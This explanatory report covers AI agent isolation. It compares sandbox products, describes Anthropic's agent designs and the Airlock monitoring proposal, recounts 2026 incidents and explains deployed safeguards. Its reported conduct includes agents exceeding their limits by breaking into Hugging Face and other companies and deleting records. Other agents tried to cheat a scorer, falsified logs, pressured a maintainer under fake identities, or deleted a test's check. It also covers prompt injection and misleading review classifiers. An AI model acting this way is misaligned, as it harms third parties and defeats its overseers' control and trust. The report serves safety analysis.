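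Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends at least a hypervisor, with a container inside it to remove privileges the software does not need.

### Five sandbox products compared

The AISI test measures what a model can do with a weakness, but not how likely a given sandbox is to have one. To study that question, Andronchik and Lokhmakov installed five products with default settings on the same type of server and applied six measures. Some measures came from direct probes, such as trying to read details of the host from inside the sandbox, and others came from public records of flaws and updates. One measure was whether anyone continuously runs fuzzing, which means feeding software large amounts of unusual input to find bugs, and publishes the results.

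| | Arrakis | E2B (self-hosted) | microsandbox | gVisor | Daytona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | Cloud Hypervisor | Firecracker | libkrun | gVisor | runc |
| Type | microVM | microVM | microVM | second kernel | container |
| Known types of kernel attack with an open route (of 14) | 12 | 7 | 11 | 5 | 11 |
| Host details visible inside (of 28 checks) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Extra protections the operator cannot add (of 6 tested) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
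| Published escape-type flaws in the engine, May 2024 to May 2026 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Engine updates | none for 471 days | none for 399 days | every 1–3 months | continuous | current |
| Continuous public fuzzing | no | no | no | yes | no |

An attack through an open route can still fail. In a microVM, the route normally leads first to the VM's own kernel, so microsandbox and Daytona differ more than their shared score of 11 suggests. The leakage results match the type of engine more closely than these scores do. The container product revealed ten details of the host, including its disk serial numbers, because it has no kernel of its own to supply different values.

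The type of engine does not predict how quickly fixes reach the user. Arrakis stayed on an old version of Cloud Hypervisor through 12 later releases, two of which fixed serious flaws. Daytona, with the weakest type of isolation, had every recent fix for its container engine. But it hard-codes a setting that turns off several of Docker's usual protections, and operators can't restore them without changing Daytona's source code.

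A lack of published vulnerabilities can also be misleading. Nobody has published one in libkrun, but the study found no public fuzzing or academic examination of it either, so nobody outside the project can tell whether it has few bugs or just hasn't been examined enough to find them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov therefore left libkrun out of their ranking by published vulnerabilities.

They also chose not to rank the products overall, since operators have different priorities. They judged that gVisor met their standard for resistance to escape without reservations, the three microVM products met it with reservations, and Daytona failed it. This partly reverses the usual order, which puts VMs above gVisor because a VM has a separate kernel. The standard gives credit for public testing and for a clean recent record, and no microVM in the study had both. No product passed all four of their tests,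 which also covered leakage, added protections and updates. They ran no attacks, so these judgements are based on design and history. They also assumed a single operator running untrusted code on its own machines, which leaves out the risk of one customer's agent reaching another's data.

### Network access and credentials

None of these barriers controls what an agent does with a connection it is allowed to use. Egress control, a separate layer, addresses part of this by sending the agent's traffic through a proxy, a program that forwards requests to approved addresses and refuses the rest. The University of Cambridge advises its developers to start by refusing outside addresses and to widen access deliberately.

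Anthropic concluded from a flaw in Claude Cowork that approving an address grants every function that anyone can reach through it. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers to work, so its proxy allowed traffic to them. An outside report showed that instructions planted in a user's file could lead Claude to send other files from the same folder to an attacker's account on those servers. The files left even though the VM was not breached and the proxy correctly confirmed that the destination was on its list. The proxy now also checks whose account a request uses, and passes only requests that carry the VM's own session token.

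The same problem can arise with any useful website. A site that lets an agent download code may also accept uploads, and a rule that allows access to the whole site permits both. A narrower rule could allow only downloads, but someone would have to work out which functions each site offers and update the rule as the site changes.

Another layer keeps passwords and keys out of the sandbox. If a Cambridge developer signs in to Claude from inside a sandbox, the system stores the token on the host, where a compromised sandbox cannot take it. Willison describes sandbox servers that can substitute the real credential when an agent's code makes a request, so the code can use a service without holding the key.

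A proxy that adds keys to an agent's requests, without letting the agent read them, prevents theft but not misuse. The agent can still delete records from a company's database, for example. Cowork reduces the possible damage by giving its VM a token with limited rights that lasts for one session. Anthropic can cancel that token without cancelling the user's own access.

### Anthropic's three designs

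Anthropic combines these layers differently in each of its three main agent products. Most of the differences come from what the agent needs to access and whether the typical user can judge what it is about to do.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Process sandbox on the user's machine | VM on the user's machine |
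| Reach | Temporary files for one session, plus connected services | Reads files on the machine and writes in the project folder; network off by default | Folders the user mounts, plus approved addresses and connected services |
| Running cost | Starting a container | Very little delay | Booting a full VM |
| Demands on the user | None | Must understand commands | None |
| Blast radius | The container | The project folder | The mounted folders |

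The design for claude.ai limits potential damage the most, but it doesn't let Claude work directly on a project stored on the user's computer. Before launch, Anthropic worked mostly on conventional security, to protect its servers from the code and its customers from one another.

Claude Code originally had no sandbox and asked the user's permission before every write, command or network connection. Users soon became less attentive to these requests. Adding the process sandbox reduced the number of permission requests by 84 per cent, because the agent no longer has to ask about actions within the sandbox's limits. The blast radius in the table holds only while the network stays off. The sandbox lets the agent read files elsewhere on the machine, so once a user allows a connection, the agent could send those files out through it.

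The sandbox also has to be in place before any untrusted code runs. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws that allowed code from a downloaded project to run before the user had said whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed them by not reading a project's settings until the user answers.

Most Cowork users are not programmers, and Anthropic did not want their safety to depend on whether they understood a command, so it used a VM with its own kernel. Users choose which folders to mount in the VM, and can make a folder read-only or allow changes but not deletions. Credentials stay in the host's password store.

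Anthropic first put the loop that runs the agent inside the VM, so Cowork stopped working if the VM failed to start. It later moved the loop to the host and left only the agent's code running inside the VM, which Willison calls the external sandbox pattern. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the VM still limits what the code can reach. It also moved local connectors, small programs that link Claude to other software, onto the host. The VM does not restrict those programs, so users and administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

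Across the three products, the standard components held and the parts Anthropic had built around them failed, including the proxy that let the files out. Anthropic says this is because attackers have tested hypervisors and gVisor for far longer than anyone has tested its own code. That is a good reason to use standard parts where possible. But Anthropic's account covers bug reports, internal exercises and experience with its products, and the tester whom Schneier quoted tested the hypervisor harder by having a cyber-capable model attack it.

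### Losing sight of the agent

Isolation can also prevent people from supervising the agent. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why their software couldn't monitor the agent inside its virtual machine (VM). That software runs on the host, where it can detect that a VM is running but not what the agent is doing in it, because the isolation that protects the host's files also blocks monitoring from the host.

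A stronger barrier can weaken monitoring unless the developer provides another way to observe the agent. This is a serious obstacle for a company whose security rules require it to monitor every machine. Anthropic currently provides event logs that administrators can collect afterwards, and it acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

If the logging software runs in the same VM as the agent, an agent that takes over the VM can alter the record of its actions. Moving the software to the host protects it from the VM, but an agent that escapes to the host can then change both the log and the rules.

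### Airlock

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) proposes a way to protect the rules and the log from both kinds of failure. The agent runs in one confidential VM and its supervising software in another, called the Airlock VM. The processor and its firmware keep the two VMs apart and protect both from the host. The design assumes that the agent has taken full control of its own VM and that the host may be helping it.

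The agent's VM has no usable disk or network device. To open a file, the agent sends a request to the Airlock VM, which checks it against the user's policy and either serves or refuses it. The Airlock VM also checks the address and the kind of request before it makes a network connection. The agent receives fake credentials, and the Airlock VM substitutes the real ones only in requests to approved addresses. Existing agents can run this way without modification.

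The Airlock VM also records every file access and network connection, combining repeated reads and writes to one open file into a single entry. It copies the records to a ledger outside the machine that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. If an attacker later takes over the Airlock VM itself, the ledger still holds the earlier records, except for some from the last few seconds before the takeover. Records of new encrypted web connections are not lost this way, because the Airlock VM opens each connection only after the ledger has recorded it.

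No commercial processor with the necessary Arm features was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues estimated performance using a small development board that imitates those features in software. They ran 12 tasks six times each, with and without Airlock, using an agent that called an OpenAI model over the internet.

| | Without Airlock | With Airlock | With Airlock and the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
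| Average time per task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds | 95.0 seconds |
| Increase over no Airlock | – | 7% | 11% |

The overhead looks small partly because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Work on the machine itself took 33 per cent longer with Airlock, at 20.7 seconds per task instead of 15.5. Bulk data transfers between the agent and its supervisor ran at 30 to 49 per cent of their normal speed. Most file operations slowed by no more than 14 per cent, but small writes that had to reach the disk immediately took two and a half times as long. Airlock would therefore barely slow an agent that mostly reasons and calls a model, but would noticeably slow one that moves large datasets. The tests did not assess whether the agent's answers were correct.

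Airlock still requires trust in the processor, its firmware and the whole Airlock VM, including its kernel. It reduces the opportunities for covert channels between the agent and the host but does not eliminate them. It also can't assess whether a permitted action is harmful. If the policy allows an agent to send email, Airlock will reliably record the connection but won't block a harmful message.

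## What went wrong when models were supposed to be isolated?

The best-documented incidents of 2026 involve cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer asks a model to break into a practice target, often to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. To find out how much damage the model could do if misused, the developer turns off the classifiers that would normally block such work and relies on isolation to keep the attack from reaching anyone else.

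In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AISI each disclosed that agents had acted against real companies or people during tests. OpenAI's agents had broken through a barrier. Anthropic's and Meta's had met no barrier because a mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

### OpenAI: first signs and a partial response

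OpenAI ran its agents in containers that had no direct internet connection during these tests, and it intended most agents to work alone. Agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch packages through Artifactory, a JFrog package store that OpenAI hosted inside its research network. Artifactory could reach the internet to download packages, and many agents used the same credentials for it. The isolation therefore depended on agents being able to use Artifactory only to get packages.

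In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the trouble to training runs in the spring. On May 8, an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it referred to files on the internet that the agent could not open. The agent tried and failed to get online through Artifactory, a package store, but left a file there in the process. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. From May 13, more agents found such notes and wrote their own, using Artifactory to exchange messages. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

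At about that time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and agents getting internet access they were not supposed to have. A month later, on June 26, agents working on an evaluation called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning of the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

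The agents' heavy use of Artifactory brought it down late on July 4. The next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it without the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights, and reported the flaw to JFrog. The rebuild also wiped the message board, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not know that the board existed or what the agents' communication meant, even though colleagues had seen it in May and again in June. They dealt with the break-in to one service but not the wider problem. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

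### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight (UTC) on July 8, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. On July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. When one of them tried to connect to the internet, OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent instead reached the internet through Artifactory, using a flaw that OpenAI had not known about when it rebuilt the service.

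The agents suspected that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, held material about their tasks. On July 10, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on the board. The next day, agents got Hugging Face's production systems to reveal internal credentials, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands on those systems. According to OpenAI, the agents went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines run as one) in under 13 hours.

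By July 13, the agents had run code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They had downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and they held credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging. They also broke into a customer's application running on Modal, a cloud platform, and stored files in someone's account at a service that OpenAI does not name. Modal says the agents did not compromise its platform.

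Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, and announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent system had carried it out. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

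OpenAI's own alert came shortly after noon on July 19, when a security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Agents had by then begun attacking OpenAI's infrastructure, and the attack on Hugging Face had not set off the alert. Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a store in OpenAI's cloud and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model, which had picked up keys and tools that earlier agents had left behind.

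On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and told OpenAI that its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on July 21.

The July 19 alert came eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems and 54 days after agents first used Artifactory to reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a series of warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's own account supports that description.

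During the test, the agents ran without Codex's automatic reviewer, the standing instructions used in OpenAI's products, or the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work in those products. OpenAI was monitoring chains of thought at the time, but had concentrated on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research runs like these. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Afterwards, OpenAI restricted access to the prototype and delayed some of its training runs.

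### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI invited two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents were instances of the internal prototype. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released but ran here without its usual safeguards.

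METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90 per cent of them soon took part.

Impossible tasks contributed to this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass off a cheat as a real solution. OpenAI's version of the test did not run the check they were trying to get around, and the attack did not improve their scores.

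METR's figures are well supported for the dates they cover. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the main board. They estimate that the transcripts capture a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and July 13.

However, the dates seriously limited the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. METR gives June 26 as the formal start, but almost everything it reviewed dates from July 7 or later. OpenAI told the investigators that it chose July 13 as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. The account of the first signs in May, and of the attack on OpenAI's own systems up to July 19, therefore comes from OpenAI, though the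 security firm CrowdStrike helped check key findings. The agreed scope also excluded the extent of the breach, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

Three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the published text. METR states that, apart from the removals the text points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

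The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. In at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. The cases they found were small, obvious experiments, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to spot. The exact counts could well be somewhat off, but it is not plausible that these weaknesses made an attack by a few agents look like one by hundreds.

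### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic began the review and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. It notified the affected organisations on July 27 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. It added a fourth incident in September.

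All four incidents took place in tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But after a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment was connected to the internet, and neither company noticed. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

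| Model | What it reached | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company that shared its name with the fictional target: credentials and several hundred rows of data | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | 15 systems that installed a malicious package it had published, and the database of a security company that owned one of them | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
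| Internal research model (one run) | One company's application, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (one run) | Third parties' systems | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

Anthropic initially judged that the Opus 4.7 case had the most serious effects, and it reported in September that the model had also deleted some of the company's records. None of the models needed to exploit a previously unknown flaw to get online.

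The fourth incident dates from January 2026. Anthropic missed it in July because the AI agent it used to search for runs that might have had internet access overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff found the set in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

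The fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and the earliest of the other three, from April, for about three months. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected in the first set of incidents, and neither had detected anything. PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 had published its package, automatically removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic only connected the episode with its own test when it searched the transcripts.

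The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic applies to its released products, though they had been through its usual safety training. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. It withdrew that view in September after studying the models' reasoning more closely, and now describes their behaviour as misaligned. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, so the revision doesn't change the lesson about isolation.

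### AISI's test with internet access

AISI runs agents inside virtual machines to protect its own systems, but in this test it gave them internet access, partly so that they could download tools and partly to match what a capable human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they are not independent examples.

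In the most serious case, that agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press a project maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent messages and files to real people, and left public notes and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because somebody was vigilant.

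The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation itself, though one might have caught the behaviour sooner. It had also turned off the model developers' cybersecurity classifiers.

No agent escaped from the sandbox or tried to. AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access, and it says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. This situation resembled the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, although some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

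### Meta, Google and later disclosures

Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) attributes the model's internet access to an error by Irregular, which also built the tests in Anthropic's incidents. A source quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the other company's internal systems. According to IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed enterprise security problem*, Irregular said the incident involved neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack.

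Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has also mentioned incidents involving Irregular and AISI, which OpenAI describes as separate from the Hugging Face attack. Irregular therefore appears in the accounts of three developers. When developers share a testing company, a mistake there can expose several of them at once, even if each protects its own network carefully.

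Google has also disclosed that its models got into other organisations' systems during tests. Then on September 7, *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported another case at OpenAI, which the company had not made public at the time. OpenAI calls it a misalignment.

### Which cases test isolation?

The table groups the main cases by what separated the agents from the outside world. Meta's case belongs in the same column as Anthropic's, but the details in that column are from Anthropic's.

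| | Barrier overcome | Barrier missing | Access granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic (four incidents), Meta | AISI |
| Intended isolation | Containers with no direct internet access | No internet access | Virtual machines, with internet access allowed |
| What failed | A shared package service | The test environment's network settings | The judgement that internet access was an acceptable risk |
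| What the agents reached | Hugging Face's production systems, outside accounts, OpenAI's research cluster | Several companies' systems and data | Real people and a public software project |
| Time to detection | 8 days from the first access to Hugging Face's systems to OpenAI's alert | Up to about 7 months | About 3 days |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security tool | Anthropic, in old transcripts | AISI's general security monitoring |
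| What was switched off | Cybersecurity classifiers, product instructions, automatic review | Classifiers and monitoring | The developers' cybersecurity classifiers |

Anthropic's incidents show that a developer can believe for months that a model is isolated when it is not. They are not evidence that capable models break out of sandboxes, because nothing blocked the route those models took to the internet, so the strength of a barrier was never tested. Stronger sandboxes would not fix the developer's mistaken belief, but checking every route to the internet before the test begins could, and Anthropic lists such checks among the measures that might have prevented the incidents. AISI's case is relevant to a different decision, which is whether to give an agent internet access at all.

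In OpenAI's case, the isolation was far from the strongest available. The agents could all reach Artifactory, a service with its own internet connection that METR understands was not designed to keep its users apart. OpenAI's direct network controls did block an agent that had already taken over its virtual machine, so that part of the isolation worked. The case is good evidence that a large group of agents can find unknown flaws in a service they have permission to use, but much weaker evidence about an air gap or a sandbox that shares no services with anything else. In response, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment, required a microVM for every workload and, at first, blocked all outgoing connections.

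Artifactory was also a widely used commercial product, which complicates Anthropic's finding that standard components held while its own additions failed. Unlike hypervisors, which are built to contain hostile code, package stores are built to distribute software, so a long commercial record is little evidence of how well one would hold back an attacker.

Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) describes another escape that year, in which researchers had told Claude Mythos Preview to try to get out of a restricted environment. The model reached the internet, messaged the researcher in charge and published details of what it had done. Like AISI's container tests, this tested the model's ability to escape. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had instructions to attack a practice target, but nobody had told them to leave the sandbox.

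One incident can also fall into more than one category. OpenAI allowed some of its training runs to fetch web pages through a controlled service. On May 26, agents in those runs used strangers' exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, without having to breach the network barrier. OpenAI has found no connection between that episode and the July intrusion.

None of these cases measures how well production safeguards work, because the testers had turned many of them off. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replayed parts of the incidents with safeguards restored. OpenAI's ordinary security monitoring was running throughout, and it raised an alarm on June 27, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. The staff who investigated correctly identified which evaluation had triggered the alarm and let the run continue.

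## How do the safeguards built into deployed systems work?

When none are switched off, eight safeguards can apply to a request to an agent: account checks, an input classifier, standing instructions, the model's training, review of proposed actions, inspection of what tools return, an output classifier and review of the whole trajectory. Products differ in which safeguards they use and in what order. A developer's request to fix a failing test illustrates where each one acts.

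### One request, eight safeguards

When the developer signs in, the service checks which models and tools the account may use. Access can also come with conditions. For example, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that everyone who uses Claude Fable 5, the safeguarded public version of Claude Mythos 5, must let Anthropic keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. Without these records, Anthropic would have little to review later.

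An input classifier then checks the request before it reaches the model. Fable 5's classifiers look for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, or AI model engineering, so a request for an ordinary repair should pass.

The harness adds standing instructions, such as which folder the agent may change and when it must ask for permission. How well the model follows them depends on its training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept its behaviour aligned for longer.

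Suppose a coding agent edits a file in the project and then asks to download a package. A person or a reviewing model decides whether to allow the command before the harness runs it. When the package's documentation comes back, a detector checks it for planted instructions before the agent reads it. In Claude Code, the detector leaves suspicious text in place and adds a warning to return to the user's request. Anthropic accepts the delay this check causes because a later search of the log would find nothing unusual. If a planted instruction has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

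As the agent writes its answer, an output classifier scores the text and can cut it off. A monitor may also review the whole trajectory, either during the work or afterwards.

Now suppose the agent made the test pass by deleting the check inside it. Neither Claude Code's auto mode nor Codex's auto-review would normally examine that edit, because both let an agent change files in the project without review. The developer may spot the change in the project's version history. If not, the trajectory monitor is the only remaining safeguard that could catch it, since training and instructions have already failed to prevent it.

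### Why permission prompts wear out

The simplest way to review an action is to ask the user, as Claude Code originally did. In early 2026, users approved about 93 per cent of these requests. By August they approved 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. But users reject only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, compared with 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

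Developers at work might be more careful than the testers, who worked in an environment set up for the study with none of their own files at risk. This difference would not explain why the testers got worse as the session went on, as expected with approval fatigue.

Users who tire of permission prompts also turn them off, for some commands or for all. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a common language such as Python to run, which in practice permits nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

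Experienced users approve an agent's actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch where the work is going instead of checking each step. Anthropic thinks this kind of oversight will get harder as agents write more ambitious commands and people run several agents at once.

A sandbox reduces the number of permission requests a user sees. Claude Code's sandbox cut them by 84 per cent, so a session that would have shown 100 requests now shows about 16. The remaining requests are mostly for actions outside the sandbox, so each one matters more. If the user approves all 16 without thinking, the sandbox protects only against actions that the agent never asks to take outside it.

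### Letting a model approve the action

Auto mode and auto-review pass these remaining decisions to a model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the version the company launched in March 2026. Read-only tools, searches and edits inside the project run without review. Shell commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere and requests to start more agents go to a classifier, unless one of the user's narrow rules already allows them. Auto mode suspends very broad rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

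The classifier is itself a language model, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6. It first gives a fast yes-or-no answer, erring on the side of blocking. If the answer is to block, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the fast answer alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones, while the two steps together blocked 0.4 per cent. The slower step also allows some dangerous actions that the fast one would block, so Anthropic has traded some safety for fewer interruptions.

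More than twenty default rules list what to block, such as destroying data, weakening security or skipping a review that protects other people. The classifier then considers whether the user authorised the action. In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code), and the agent tried to delete them from the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

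Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to win approval, and it removes the tools' output so that instructions planted in a web page never reach the classifier. But without this information, the classifier can't always determine where the agent got a detail. If the agent cancels a job by number, for instance, the number might have come from a search, or the agent might have made it up.

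By contrast, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for Codex's reviewing agent, the reviewer sees the agent's visible updates and relevant tool output as well as the user's messages, but not the hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks. This access gives it more evidence about whether a request is reasonable, but also more text that could mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, but do not attribute this to the extra context.

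Auto-review considers only requests to cross a boundary, such as leaving the sandbox or opening a new website, whereas auto mode can work without a sandbox. Both systems explain their refusals and tell the agent to find a safer route rather than a way around the block. Codex stops to ask a person for approval about 200 times less often with auto-review than with manual approval.

Both systems also limit repeated attempts. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the run if there is nobody to ask. Codex interrupts the agent after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A hypothetical reviewer that misses one dangerous request in ten shows why. If each new attempt is an independent chance, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts gets through is

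1 − 0.9ᵏ

which is 27 per cent for three attempts and 88 per cent for 20.

Anthropic has added a "hard deny" rule against data theft, such as sending source code or passwords to an outside address. The classifier should never override this rule, even at the user's request, so a user who wants to take a blocked action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The rule is still a deployment safeguard with a miss rate, because a model has to recognise that an action falls under it.

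On August 14, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans. Its main argument was that auto mode blocked far more of the dangerous commands in the experiment than the testers did. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

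### Training classifiers against misuse

Reviewers such as auto mode mainly protect users from an agent's mistakes and offer little protection against a user who wants to do harm. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Misuse classifiers are one such safeguard.

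*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains its classifiers. The researchers first write a "constitution", a list of what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, and applying known jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get around a model's safeguards. They add harmless text from contractors and train a smaller or similar-sized language model to label all the examples. To cover a new danger, they can change the constitution and generate new examples.

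The permitted list matters as much as the forbidden one. A classifier that saw only dangerous chemistry in training could learn to block chemistry.

The 2025 system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the response. The output classifier re-estimated after every token how likely the complete response was to be harmful, and stopped the response if the estimate passed a threshold. Users could therefore read an answer as the model wrote it. The two classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

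### From two classifiers to a probe

Some harmful exchanges look innocent to a classifier that sees only the prompt or only the response. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the separate prompt and response classifiers with one that reads both together. It needed 50% more computing power than the pair, so they added a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and passes on only suspicious exchanges. The smaller classifier could raise many false alarms, because users never noticed them unless the larger classifier agreed.

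If running the larger classifier on everything costs 1, the approximate cost of such a cascade is

cost = *c* + *p*

where *c* is the cost of screening and *p* is the share of traffic passed on. The small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about 10 per cent, which gives 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. Screening therefore accounted for about 77 per cent of the total.

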